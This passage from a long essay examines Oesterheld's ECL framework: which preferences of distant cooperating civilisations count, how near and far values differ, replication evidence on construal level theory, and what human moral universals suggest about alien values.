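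Classifying preferences as moral or non-moral would matter if the two conflicted. A stranger might prefer a distant world of explorers, feuds and tragic poetry to a contented, uneventful one. A helper who counted only moral preferences might create the contented world instead of the one she would choose. The helper would also ignore much of what matters to the art lover in Oesterheld's first illustration of a trade. Decision theory doesn't require excluding non-moral preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, "value" means value according to the agent in question, and the basic theory leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

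### Instinct and reasoning

According to dual-process accounts of morality, such as the psychologist Joshua Greene's, people make moral judgements through both fast emotional reactions and slower reasoning, and the two can conflict. Oesterheld doubts that many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, could bring themselves to commit murder or torture, even if they were sure it would have the best results.

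Such a person acts on instinct when the victim is in front of her. But her reasoning might decide if she could choose which of two distant worlds should exist, one where five people die or one where a single person does. A helper who wants to know whether her instinct or her reasoning counts must therefore ask which would decide a choice about distant worlds.

Where a preference comes from doesn't settle whether a helper should satisfy it. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed in 2016 that human values divide into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. A parent's attachment to her child is presumably one of the mammalian values, but few parents would want a helper to ignore it. Prejudices are often instinctive too, and people may not endorse them. But *What are biases, anyway?* classifies prejudices as having the same form as preferences.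 To discount a prejudice, a helper has to appeal to something else the person wants, such as her wish to be rid of it.

### Wants that choices do not reveal

Oesterheld lists three kinds of preference that people's choices may not reveal: those they are too weak-willed to act on, those about fiction, and those for impossible states of affairs.

Weakness of will, or akrasia, leads people to procrastinate and abandon their diets. *What are biases, anyway?* describes it as giving some short-term preferences more weight than longer-term ones. Research published in 2011 by Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust found a similar gap between what people endorse and what they do. As Oesterheld summarises it, ethicists are much more likely than other people to condemn eating meat, but differ little, if at all, in how much meat they eat. Their disapproval might be insincere, or sincere but weaker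 than their appetite.

Observing the behaviour of distant minds wouldn't settle what they prefer. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* argues that preferences are part of how we interpret an agent, rather than a fact about the world. The same behaviour could come from someone pursuing a goal competently or from someone pursuing the opposite goal and getting everything wrong. A man who buys cigarettes could be good at getting nicotine or extremely bad at protecting his health. Humans tend to interpret one another in the same way, so their interpretations feel natural, but someone trying to help distant minds can't assume that they would interpret themselves as she does.

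Readers can care deeply about how a story ends without trying to make the author change it. Someone who wishes Anna Karenina had lived might still refuse a version of the novel in which she does, because it would be a worse book. A distant helper who wrote that version would not be helping that reader. Other readers do act on such wishes. Many wrote to Arthur Conan Doyle to protest after he killed off Sherlock Holmes in 1893, and their wish would count because it guided their actions.

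Preferences for impossible things can guide action too, as long as the agent doesn't know they are impossible. For centuries, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, until an 1882 proof showed that nobody could. A reader of Oesterheld's post *Decision theory and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes* argued similarly that if a coin toss decides whether an agent can win a prize, winning counts as impossible for her only once she knows the result. But a helper who knows about the 1882 proof can't square the circle for anyone. At most, she can serve some other want behind the attempt, such as a love of geometry.

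### The argument for action-guiding preferences

Oesterheld's argument for serving exactly the action-guiding preferences has three premises.

1. By definition, an agent who chooses between two actions takes the one that better suits her action-guiding preferences.
2. Cooperators' decisions are correlated. If she counts only other agents' action-guiding preferences, this is evidence that they count only hers.
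3. She does best, by those preferences, if others count all of them and nothing else.

It follows that she will choose to serve the action-guiding preferences of other cooperators.

The first premise needs a broad definition of "action-guiding". Hardly anyone has knowingly made a choice that affects another universe. If a preference counted only when it had already influenced a choice, almost no preferences about distant civilisations would qualify, and helpers would have almost none to satisfy. The premise works better if an action-guiding preference is one that would decide the agent's choice between two outcomes if she had that choice. An ethicist who eats meat may then count as wanting fewer factory farms in distant worlds, because she would press a button to abolish them if she could keep her own diet.

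The third premise is not always true. Suppose half of all cooperators care only about happiness in distant places, and the other half care equally about happiness and fascination. If cooperators divide their help in proportion to all these preferences, three quarters of it goes towards happiness. If they count only moral preferences, and the preference for fascination is not moral, all of it does. The first half would therefore do better under the moral-only rule, which ignores none of their preferences.

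Oesterheld discusses a similar problem in weighting different agents' values. An agent who uses a trick to exclude others from the compromise has evidence that others are excluding her in different ways. If the first half choose the moral-only rule because it favours them, they should expect the second half to choose a rule that suits its own tastes. The argument for action-guiding preferences therefore works only if agents choose a rule without first checking whether it favours them.

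An impartial rule also gives weight to cruel preferences. A sadist who wants distant creatures tortured has an action-guiding preference, and nothing in the argument excludes it. Helpers would still have reason to prevent torture if, as seems likely, far more cooperators want it prevented than want it to happen. But that reason depends on how common and how strong each preference is.

### Why serve preferences that guide nothing yet?

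Oesterheld doesn't resolve a tension between this argument and idealisation. His meat-eater might stop approving of meat if she were better informed, but that hypothetical disapproval doesn't guide anything she does today, so it is unclear why a helper should act on it.

One answer is that information often changes what people do without changing what they want, as in the poisoned water example. This answer covers mistakes about how to achieve something, but not cases where information would give someone a new concern.

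Another answer is that the wish to have one's preferences idealised can itself guide action. People pay for second opinions, ask friends to tell them when they are wrong, and hire advisers to act on facts they don't have time to learn. Someone who does these things already wants help that reflects what she would think with better information. So following strangers' meta-preferences is consistent with serving their action-guiding preferences. Those meta-preferences also limit how much a helper should idealise, because a person may want others to correct her about medicine but not about religion.

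A third answer is that the idealised preferences may guide action later. Oesterheld expects our descendants to be smarter and better at finding out how to help distant cooperators. If many cooperators elsewhere belong to similarly advanced civilisations, their actions may already reflect facts that people on Earth have yet to learn. Imagining what better informed people would want is then a way to predict what guides those cooperators. But this answer supports serving the views that agents will actually reach, which may differ from those they would reach under ideal conditions.

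These answers lead to different conclusions depending on the meat-eater's attitudes. In one version, she takes injured animals to the vet and eats meat because she believes farm animals hardly suffer. She already acts on her concern for animals, so reducing factory farming serves that concern. In another version, she feels nothing for farm animals but would start to care if she visited a slaughterhouse. If she generally looks for facts that might change her mind and wants others to take such facts into account, a helper has reason to serve the view she would hold if informed.

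In a third version, she would also change her mind after a visit, but she turns off every documentary on the subject and wants nobody to second-guess her. The first two answers don't support serving her informed view, and the third does only if she or her successors will eventually look at the evidence. It seems most defensible to correct people's mistakes about how to get what they want, but to give them new concerns only if they want others to do so.

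### Keeping a rule and wanting others to keep it

A helper may not need to idealise even this third meat-eater's preferences. Her approval may be mostly about what she eats herself, and abolishing factory farms in another universe wouldn't affect her meals, so even a slight concern for animals might lead her to favour it. Oesterheld has the impression that most people in Western countries would support abolishing bullfighting, although most don't care enough about animals to become vegetarian. This impression, if correct, fits the idea that people are more willing to act on their concern for animals when it doesn't affect their own meals.

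The same distinction applies to moral rules. Someone who refuses to lie has a preference about her own conduct, which only she can satisfy. If she also wants less lying everywhere, a distant civilisation can help by becoming more honest. One way to separate these preferences is to ask which could still be satisfied in a world she had no part in. Only her preference for less lying everywhere could be.

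Many donors have both kinds of preference. Someone may give to charity to be a generous person, to relieve poverty, or both. A helper elsewhere can relieve poverty but can't make the donor generous.

Self-directed rules are common in ethics. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, published in 2014, 23.6 per cent described themselves as consequentialists. Another 44.1 per cent favoured deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, or virtue ethics, which focuses on character, and 32.3 per cent chose "other". But in the same survey, 68.2 per cent would divert the runaway trolley and 7.6 per cent would not. Oesterheld concludes that most people care about consequences to some extent, even if they let rules override that concern. He also suspects that most defenders of rules would see some appeal in reducing the amount of torture in the multiverse.

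It can still be hard to tell what a rule-keeper wants from others. Suppose a stranger never lies, and a helper could prevent ten lies by telling one. If the stranger wants as few lies as possible, she would want the helper to lie, even though she wouldn't do it herself. But she might want others to be as strict as she is and refuse to lie even to prevent other lies. A helper who didn't know which she wanted could look for ways to encourage honesty without lying. This would serve either preference and let the helper keep any rule of their own against lying.

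### Values that a helper cannot serve

A helper still can't satisfy some preferences about the world. Oesterheld's Namuhs care only about their own species, which couldn't exist under our laws of physics. Humans have nothing to offer them, because they don't care even about simulated Namuhs. They might otherwise seem ideal partners, since they are even more inclined than humans to think about puzzles like Newcomb's problem.

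A small change in the Namuhs' values would make it possible for humans to help them. Oesterheld points out that some people who seem to favour their own species value a trait they think only that species has, such as consciousness, language or the ability to recognise oneself in a mirror. If the Namuhs cared about every creature with language, they would have reason to care how human lives went. If they cared about simulated Namuhs, humans might one day be able to create some.

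Humans and similar civilisations cannot help the Namuhs if the Namuhs have their original values, but civilisations in regions with the right physics could, and the Namuhs could help humans in turn. Chi and Aldred give an example of three agents to show that help can go round in a circle even when no two agents can exchange favours directly. The Namuhs could therefore still be cooperators whose values count, although humans would have no use for knowing those values.

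Oesterheld's advanced mathematicians are also hard to help, but for a different reason. They want new and interesting mathematical knowledge to exist, no matter where. They would value a proof of the Riemann hypothesis highly but the three-billionth digit of π very little. Once one of them knows a result, discovering it again adds nothing. They are also the best mathematicians in the multiverse, so they will probably discover almost anything that a helper could.

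Suppose a result that others offer them has a one in a thousand chance of being something they would otherwise miss. With the correlation used earlier, cooperation would be worthwhile for them only if a successful favour were worth at least about 1,667 times what they gave up. They would probably do better to continue their own work. If they don't cooperate, ECL gives others no reason to help them, even if someone occasionally could.

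### One proof, somewhere

The mathematicians' wants, like the wish to have the Riemann hypothesis settled somewhere, pose another difficulty because they can't be split into separate contributions from each region. Oesterheld thinks the same may be true of concern for biodiversity. If someone wants as many species as possible to exist somewhere, a second copy of a rainforest doesn't help, because it contains no new species.

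When agents who reason alike all want the same proof to exist, any fixed decision can fail, because they may all work on the proof and waste most of their effort, or all leave it to someone else. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game adapted from Hofstadter, in which twenty people each decide whether to send a telegram. If exactly five do, each of those five wins $1 billion; otherwise nobody wins anything. If all twenty make the same choice, they are certain to lose. Their best strategy is for each to send a telegram with a probability of one quarter, which succeeds about 20 per cent of the time.

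Randomising can work much better for a proof, since extra proofs are wasteful but don't undo the first. Suppose there are 1,000 cooperating civilisations, an attempt always succeeds and uses resources worth 1 unit, and having at least one proof is worth 100 units in total. If every civilisation tries, they use 1,000 units to gain 100. They do best if each tries with a probability of about 0.46 per cent. On average, between four and five will then try, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 per cent. Their expected net gain is about 94 units, compared with 99 if they could appoint one civilisation to do the work.

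The players might do better still if one choice stood out to all of them. If they were numbered from 1 to 20, they could all expect players 1 to 5 to send telegrams. Distant civilisations have no such numbering, and no shared conventions like driving on the right. But Oesterheld notes that small differences in how easily each party can act often settle who should act, as when the person nearest a window opens it. Similarly, civilisations that are unusually good at mathematics are the natural ones to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who thinks such civilisations probably exist can leave the proof to them.

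Oesterheld places the mathematicians in a finite universe because in an infinite one, every piece of knowledge might already exist in some Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance from random fluctuations. If so, a preference for a proof to exist at least once somewhere would already be satisfied.

Oesterheld suspects that most people who care about the multiverse have values that mostly add up across regions. A cooperator could simplify her task by ignoring everyone else, but he warns that this would make other cooperators more likely to ignore her values too.

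## How concern changes with distance

Values that add up across regions can still give some regions more weight than others. Most people care more about what happens nearby, and they may want different things for nearby and distant places. Both are separate from how much the values of distant civilisations differ from ours. A civilisation in another galaxy might want for itself exactly what people on Earth want for themselves, but care nothing about Earth. Another might have tastes no human shares and still care equally about every region.

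### Near values and far values

Oesterheld expects that many people who favour legalising cannabis would still feel mildly annoyed or uncomfortable if their best friend, spouse or daughter started smoking it regularly. Their opinion about the law mostly concerns strangers rather than people close to them. He calls an agent's values about close things its near values and its values about distant things its far values, where the distance can be in space, time or social relation.

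Only far values matter for ECL, because each cooperator is distant from nearly all the others. A distant cooperator's near values concern her friends, family and region, which nobody elsewhere can affect. Earth is distant from her, so her preferences about Earth are far values. Oesterheld adds that people on Earth want only their own far values to guide distant helpers, so they should consult only far values when helping others.

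Suppose a mother in a distant civilisation forbids her daughter to smoke cannabis but would oppose a ban anywhere else. Someone who wanted to help her but knew only her household rule might ban cannabis on Earth, which is the opposite of what she wants.

Everyday behaviour would therefore be a poor guide to far values even if a helper could observe it. Oesterheld thinks people act mostly on their near values, and did so in the environment where humans evolved, with politics as a notable exception. If he is right, how someone votes may reveal more about what she wants for distant places than how she treats her neighbours does.

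### Agents who care mostly about their own region

Some agents may have hardly any values that concern distant events. Oesterheld infers from charitable giving that most people are altruistic to some extent but care more about near events. People in rich countries usually prefer local causes, although their money could achieve more in poor countries. The difference in concern may be smaller than this suggests, since donors may also doubt that money sent abroad reaches the people who need it.

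A small example shows how little others can do for someone who cares mostly about home. Suppose an agent gives 95 per cent of her concern to her own region and 5 per cent to all other regions together. If each region has a score from 0 to 100 for how well things are going there by her standards, her utility is

0.95 × (score of her own region) + 0.05 × (average score of the other regions)

If cooperators raised every other region from 0 to 100, her utility would rise by 5, as much as it would from an improvement of about 5.3 points at home. For each point she gives up at home, the cooperators must raise the average elsewhere by 19 points for her to break even, assuming that her cooperation guarantees theirs. With the correlation used earlier, they must raise it by about 32. If she gives no weight to other regions, the cooperators can't compensate her.

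More helpers wouldn't change these figures, because her 5 per cent covers all the other regions together. Suppose instead that she discounts each distant individual, caring a thousand times less about a distant person than about a neighbour, and adds up her concern for everyone. If there are a million other regions as populous as hers, she cares a thousand times more about them in total than about her own. A strong preference for nearby people therefore doesn't exclude someone from ECL, as long as her concern for distant places grows with the number of people there.

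Other agents may ignore distant universes because they find the idea absurd. It is hard to tell whether they disbelieve the physics or just don't care. Oesterheld notes that there may be no clear practical difference between a belief and a preference when the belief makes no testable prediction. A helper would still want to know whether the cause is disbelief or indifference, because better information might correct a mistaken belief but would not necessarily create concern.

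An agent's ignorance of distant regions is less of an obstacle to cooperation than indifference to what happens there. An agent who has never heard of regions like ours can't set out to help them, but she may care about suffering wherever it occurs and may already cooperate with the regions she does know about. Agents can cooperate in a circle, each helping the next, so others can have reason to serve her values here even though she does nothing for theirs.

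### How far moral concern extends

In research published in 2019, the psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues asked participants to divide 100 units of moral concern among 16 groups. These ranged from immediate family through compatriots and all of humanity to animals, alien life and everything in existence. Liberals gave more of their units to groups beyond humanity than conservatives did.

This suggests that at least some people's concern could extend to other civilisations, but the units were imaginary, so participants gave up nothing of their own by dividing them. Because the total was fixed, participants could also give more to aliens only by giving less to someone else, whereas a person can start to care about distant beings without loving her family less.

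In another task, participants marked how far their moral circle extended. Someone who marked an outer ring included everyone inside it too, and may still have cared far more about those at the centre. The heat maps of these answers therefore don't show that liberals care more about distant things than about their families, though people often misread them that way. ECL depends on how much people care about distant beings as well as on whether they care at all.

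The philosopher Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues published experiments on moral relativism in 2011. In one story, a man kills his child because he finds the child unattractive. Two individuals disagree about whether this was wrong, and participants rated how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken. Participants agreed most when both individuals came from the participants' own culture, less when one belonged to an isolated warrior society, and least when one was a "Pentar", an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

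Oesterheld cites this research alongside evidence that people have weaker attitudes towards distant things. But the Pentar in the story only judges the killing. Participants may have thought that the Pentar isn't mistaken to approve, because its mind is so unlike ours, while still wanting the child to live. Someone can be a relativist about the moral beliefs of extraterrestrials and still care a great deal about what happens to them.

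### Abstract and concrete thinking

Oesterheld explains the difference between near and far values with construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed and reviewed in 2010. Psychological distance is how far something seems from a person's here and now. Things can be distant in time or space, socially (a stranger rather than a friend) or in likelihood (an improbable event rather than a probable one). According to the theory, people think of distant things abstractly, in terms of their purpose and a few central features, and of close things concretely and in detail.

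*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) uses a friend's wedding to illustrate the idea that people think more abstractly about distant events. A year beforehand, a guest thinks about well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from her hotel to the ceremony. Oesterheld acknowledges that the connection between distance and abstraction is loose, because a science fiction film can make people think concretely about a very distant civilisation.

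If the theory is true, it would help a cooperator in two ways. First, if all kinds of distance lead to the same abstract thinking, research on people's attitudes to strangers or to next year could inform a first guess about how people care about alien civilisations, which hardly anyone has studied. Second, if far values concern only the central features of a situation, they should be less fragile than near values, so a rough model of them might be good enough.

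Oesterheld also expects many other evolved species to share the two ways of thinking. Every animal has to deal with its immediate surroundings, so concrete thinking probably evolved first. A species that builds a civilisation must also plan ahead, imagine tools it doesn't yet have and live in large groups. To do so, it needs to keep track of what stays the same about distant things. Since the two ways of thinking solve different problems, he suggests that they evolved separately.

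This makes it plausible that aliens can think abstractly. It gives less reason to expect their near and far values to differ, because a mind could think about distant places in less detail and still want the same things there as it does nearby.

### Moral judgement at a distance

In 2008, Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope tested the theory's implications for moral judgement. If people judge distant acts by general principles and pay less attention to circumstances, they should condemn distant wrongs more harshly and admire distant good deeds more. In one experiment, 58 participants read about three offensive acts with mitigating details, such as a brother and sister who have sex only once and use contraception. Some imagined the acts happening the next day and others the next year. Another 40 participants judged six acts from either their own viewpoint or someone else's. In another experiment,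 47 participants rated good deeds with less flattering details, such as a fashion company's donation to the poor that increases its sales. All these experiments supported the theory.

In 2012, Han Gong and Douglas Medin reported the opposite. They put people in an abstract frame of mind by repeatedly asking why they should do something, or in a concrete one by repeatedly asking how. People in the concrete frame of mind made more extreme moral judgements. Gong and Medin also repeated one of the 2008 experiments on 36 Americans and again found the reverse of the original result.

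In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to settle the conflict by repeating, with students in Belgrade, three of the 2008 experiments and one of Gong and Medin's. They used the original materials and samples large enough to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones.

| Comparison | Students | Average ratings | Result |
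|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongs next year or tomorrow | 116 | −2.32 and −2.44 (−5 is worst) | No clear difference |
| Wrongs from another person's viewpoint or one's own | 105 | 3.91 and 3.47 (5 is worst) | Harsher from the other viewpoint, as the theory predicts |
| Good deeds next year or tomorrow | 84 | 4.55 and 4.87 (7 is best) | No clear difference |
| Wrongs after "why" or "how" questions | 48 | −0.83 and −1.72 (−5 is worst) | Harsher after "how", contrary to the theory |

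The pattern stayed the same when they combined their data with those of the earlier laboratories. The one result that supported the theory is the least relevant to distant civilisations, because students in the more distant condition judged the acts from the viewpoint of a specific person they knew, and the acts themselves were no further away.

Žeželj and Jokić suggest that people may judge an act more harshly after "how" questions because they imagine it more vividly and react more emotionally, or because the mitigating details sound like poor excuses. Gong and Medin, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, stress that "how" questions have consistently led to harsher condemnation, but find the results for distance in time puzzling. According to *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, abstract thinking makes moral judgements more extreme only when the wrongdoer is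 thinking more about an ultimate aim than about the immediate act. If the effect depends on such details, a helper can't easily predict how it would affect a stranger's view of Earth.

Other research suggests that distance makes people judge harmful acts less strictly. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested whether people's judgements of seven harmful acts depended on when and where the acts happened, and on whether an authority figure approved of them. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* extended the research to Seoul and Los Angeles. People in both cities, like those in the societies studied earlier, considered harmful acts less wrong if they happened far away or at a distant time, or if authorities approved of them.

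The proposed explanation is that condemning wrongdoers benefits an individual most within her own social circle, so natural selection would favour stronger reactions to wrongs committed there. This reasoning could apply to other social species at least as easily as Oesterheld's does, but it is less convenient for ECL, because it suggests that their far values might be weaker versions of their near values rather than more principled ones.

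### Does distance make people think abstractly?

A theory that explains far values by abstract thinking also depends on distance making people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues tested this directly with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door.

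The researchers measured each effect as the difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. Participants who imagined doing the actions next year chose abstract descriptions slightly more often than those who imagined doing them tomorrow. The effect was 0.08, or about a third of one extra abstract choice out of 19. The original experiment, which had only 32 participants, found an effect of 0.92. Replacing a nearby place with a distant city had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 originally. Giving an event a 5 per cent chance of happening instead of 95 per cent had an effect of 0.03. The last two effects were not clearly different from zero.

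The apparent effect of social distance disappeared when the researchers took into account that abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering. Before that adjustment, the effect was −0.27, the opposite direction to the one predicted, because participants chose more abstract descriptions for people who resembled them.

Weak methods don't obviously explain these results. In a separate check, participants rated the distant situations as much more distant than the close ones. Scores on the questionnaire also change a lot when researchers directly ask people to think abstractly, although it covers only the difference between why and how someone does something. Excluding the participants who failed a comprehension check, about 17 per cent, barely changed the estimates, but even the small effect of time was then no longer clearly different from zero.

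A published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, disputes the conclusion. It attributes the failure to participants who were inattentive or answering in a second language, poor translations, and confusing or weak ways of creating distance. It also reports that a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment both found an effect of time.

Other replications have been discouraging too. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) twice failed to reproduce the effect of likelihood, with more than three times as many participants as the original experiments. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate when repeated with 6,513 participants in total. Earlier positive results are less reassuring than their number suggests, because many came from small samples. The typical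 experiment on distance and abstraction had about 70 participants and could reliably detect only effects more than eight times as large as the one the 2026 project found for time.

Time may well have a small effect, but the evidence doesn't support treating the four kinds of distance as interchangeable, so research on how people think about next year, or about strangers in another city, is weak evidence of how they care about another universe. The distinction between near and far values still holds, since it requires only that people want different things for close and distant places. But without the theory, a helper has less reason to expect that all humans, or aliens, have abstract far values.

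### Should reflection remove the difference?

Oesterheld considers whether the gap between near and far values is a cognitive bias that a helper should correct when idealising a stranger's values. It isn't obvious whether the near values or the far ones should change. The parents who want cannabis to be legal could stop objecting to their daughter smoking it, or start wanting fewer people to smoke it anywhere.

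He finds some support for trusting abstract thinking. In several experiments that Trope and Liberman describe, people who thought abstractly judged options more by how desirable they were and less by how easy they were to achieve. Their answers seemed to reflect their values, while the answers of people who thought concretely depended more on local circumstances such as social pressure or a lack of self-control. Other researchers have linked abstract thinking to greater flexibility and a better understanding of the views of people whose interests conflict with one's own.

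But people may also endorse admirable principles at a distance because they don't have to act on them. Oesterheld recognises that the same findings could mean abstract thinking makes people more hypocritical. The psychologist Joris Lammers found in 2012 that abstract thinking made people harsher about others' questionable behaviour but more lenient about their own. Oesterheld also mentions research linking abstract thinking to overconfidence and to the illusion of understanding how things work.

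Someone could argue instead that only concrete thinking produces real moral judgements, because a person who thinks abstractly may imagine a situation wrongly or not imagine it at all. A voter might support a distant war until she sees what it does to one town. Concrete thinking can also distort judgement. For example, people give more to help one identifiable victim than to help many, although a 2016 meta-analysis found this effect to be small.

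Moral philosophers use both ways of thinking. The drowning child argument relies on picturing a particular rescue, while John Rawls's original position involves choosing rules for a society without knowing who you will be in it. Oesterheld finds useful arguments of both kinds and concludes that neither way of thinking is morally superior overall. This seems right, especially since much of the psychological evidence comes from a research tradition whose results have been hard to replicate.

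Some differences between near and far values come from mistakes. If the voter supports the war only because she is misinformed about it, accurate information would correct her far values without making her care about foreigners as much as her family. Other differences need no correction. A father can love his own children most while knowing that other children matter just as much to their parents. The parents in the cannabis example can consistently want adults to be free to smoke and hope that their daughter won't, because a law and a daughter's habits are different things to care about. Oesterheld warns that removing the gap between near and far values may violate many agents' meta-preferences, and people who value their loyalties would probably object to a procedure that treated those loyalties as errors.

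A helper's answer could greatly change how much an agent seems to gain from ECL. Suppose the agent who gives 95 per cent of her concern to her own region would, on reflection, divide it equally between home and elsewhere. With perfect correlation, she would then need only one point elsewhere to compensate for each point she gave up at home, instead of 19. With the weaker correlation used earlier, she would need 1.7 instead of 32.

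But the agent decides whether to cooperate based on her current values. If she would refuse to give up one point at home for 10 points elsewhere, she won't make the trade just because her idealised self would. A helper who treated her as impartial would be counting on cooperation she has no reason to offer, unless she already wants to correct her partiality or her descendants will be more impartial.

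How much a helper has to know also depends on how reflection closes the gap. If reflection weakened the agent's attachment to home but left her wishes for distant places unchanged, the helper would still need to know only those wishes. If it led her to judge distant places by the detailed standards she applies at home, the helper would have to learn those standards too, including what she thinks of her daughter's habits.

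## What human values suggest about distant ones

Once a helper has decided which of a stranger's wishes to count, she has to find out what they are, and she can study only her own civilisation. Oesterheld sees two ways to learn about the values of other civilisations. One is to study people on Earth, ideally those who accept superrational reasoning, but also humans in general because so few people accept it. The other is to study the processes that produce values, such as evolution, and work out what they would produce elsewhere. He recommends starting with human values and then asking whether those processes would favour them on most planets or just happened to do so here.

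### One civilisation as evidence

Let θ be the proportion of civilisations that hold some value, such as concern for the suffering of strangers. Suppose a helper initially considers every proportion between 0 and 1 equally likely. She then learns that humanity holds the value, and treats humanity as one random draw from all civilisations. If the true proportion is θ, the probability of drawing a civilisation with the value is also θ. Bayes' rule therefore turns her flat distribution into one with density 2θ, which favours high proportions. The expected proportion is the average of θ under this density:

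∫₀¹ θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3

The probability that the proportion is below x is x², so the central 95 per cent interval runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99. She should expect the value to be common, but she can't rule out that only a sixth of civilisations hold it. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Evidence | Expected proportion | Central 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
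| Humanity holds the value | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| Humanity lacks the value | 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.84 |
| Humanity and one independent civilisation hold it | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| Sixty independent civilisations all hold it | 0.98 | 0.94 to over 0.99 |

A single decision about whether to help depends on the expected proportion of recipients who hold the value. Suppose that help is useful only to those who hold it, and that others match the helper's choice 80 per cent of the time. If she has no evidence about who holds the value, the benefit must be more than 3.3 times what she gives up. The single observation that humanity holds it lowers this threshold modestly, to 2.5 times.

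The result also depends on the starting assumption. Most conceivable goals, such as maximising paperclips, are probably very rare. If she began with a density proportional to (1 − θ)⁸, which has an average of 10 per cent, learning that humanity holds the value would raise the average only to about 18 per cent. The benefit would then have to be about nine times the cost. She cannot determine which starting distribution is right by observing humanity.

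Even on the generous assumption, the complete set of human values could be rare. If humanity holds ten values that occur independently of one another, a random civilisation should share six or seven of them on average, but the chance that it shares all ten is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent. A value that no human holds might still occur in a third of civilisations. Oesterheld therefore thinks that cooperators will eventually need a way to come up with values that nobody on Earth has.

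He also doubts that humanity is a random draw from the relevant population. Most cooperators elsewhere might be artificial intelligences or whole-brain emulations (computer simulations of scanned brains), and other evolved agents might be very different from us.

### Why eight billion people count as one draw

Humanity is closer to one observation of what civilisations value than to eight billion, because humans inherited their brains from the same ancestors, grew up on the same planet and learned much of their morality from one another. If eight billion independent draws all had a value, almost every civilisation would have to hold it. Studying more humans is instead like taking one coin from a bag and tossing it a billion times, which shows almost exactly how biased that coin is but leaves the other coins unexamined.

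Survey statisticians use a formula for samples in which people come from the same group. If ρ is the correlation between two members of a group, n members provide about as much information about the average across all groups as this many independent observations:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If any two humans' values had a correlation of ρ compared with the whole range of civilisations, a large number of humans would count as about 1/ρ independent observations. All eight billion people would count as about two at a correlation of 0.5, and about 1.1 at a correlation of 0.9.

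If some human societies hold a value and others reject it, human biology and intelligence don't guarantee it, and it would be surprising if alien biology and intelligence did. If every human society holds a value, culture alone probably isn't responsible, but the cause could be something peculiar to humans. Cross-cultural research is therefore better at showing that a value depends on local history than at showing that it is common in the multiverse.

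### Inventories of human values

Oesterheld finds it useful to start with the lists that psychologists and other researchers have made of what people care about. One of the best known is Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph's moral foundations theory, which originally had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to *Separate and unequal*, the current version has six because it splits fairness into treating people equally and rewarding them in proportion to their contributions. Haidt and his colleagues found that American-style liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while social conservatives use all the foundations.

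Shalom Schwartz's theory covers what people want from life as well as what they consider right. It arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values tend to be compatible, while opposite ones tend to conflict. A 2012 revision divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. For a distant helper, universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, is more relevant than benevolence, which is concern for the people one is close to.

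The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel map countries by their values on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Other researchers use more dimensions. Geert Hofstede uses six and Fons Trompenaars uses seven.

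These lists give a helper terms for describing values, but they differ partly because their makers were answering different questions. A map of cultural differences, for example, leaves out anything that every country wants equally, although a helper would most like to know about those shared wants. The lists may also be incomplete for humans. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether current theories cover all the moral concerns of non-Western societies, and looks for categories in traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment, without starting from a theory. If psychologists can overlook some human concerns, they will probably overlook more of an alien species' concerns.

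### Values that most societies share

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) looks directly for moral universals. It tests the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, bravery, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

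They used an archive of anthropologists' reports and chose 60 societies from around the world, ranging from small bands of hunter-gatherers to modern states. From more than 600 sources, they extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

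The agreement is near-unanimous in the sense that these societies rarely if ever condemned the behaviours, but researchers did not find approval of all seven everywhere. On average, a society's records contained evidence for 4.4 of them. The others may be missing only because no anthropologist wrote about them, since societies with longer records tended to show more of the seven. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns more generally that studies of this kind suffer from missing information, unrepresentative samples and outdated ways of classifying what anthropologists recorded.

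In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the research to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words connected with each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and calculated how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Differences between regions accounted for at most about 6 per cent of the variation in any of the seven scores. Differences between ways of making a living, such as herding and farming, accounted for even less.

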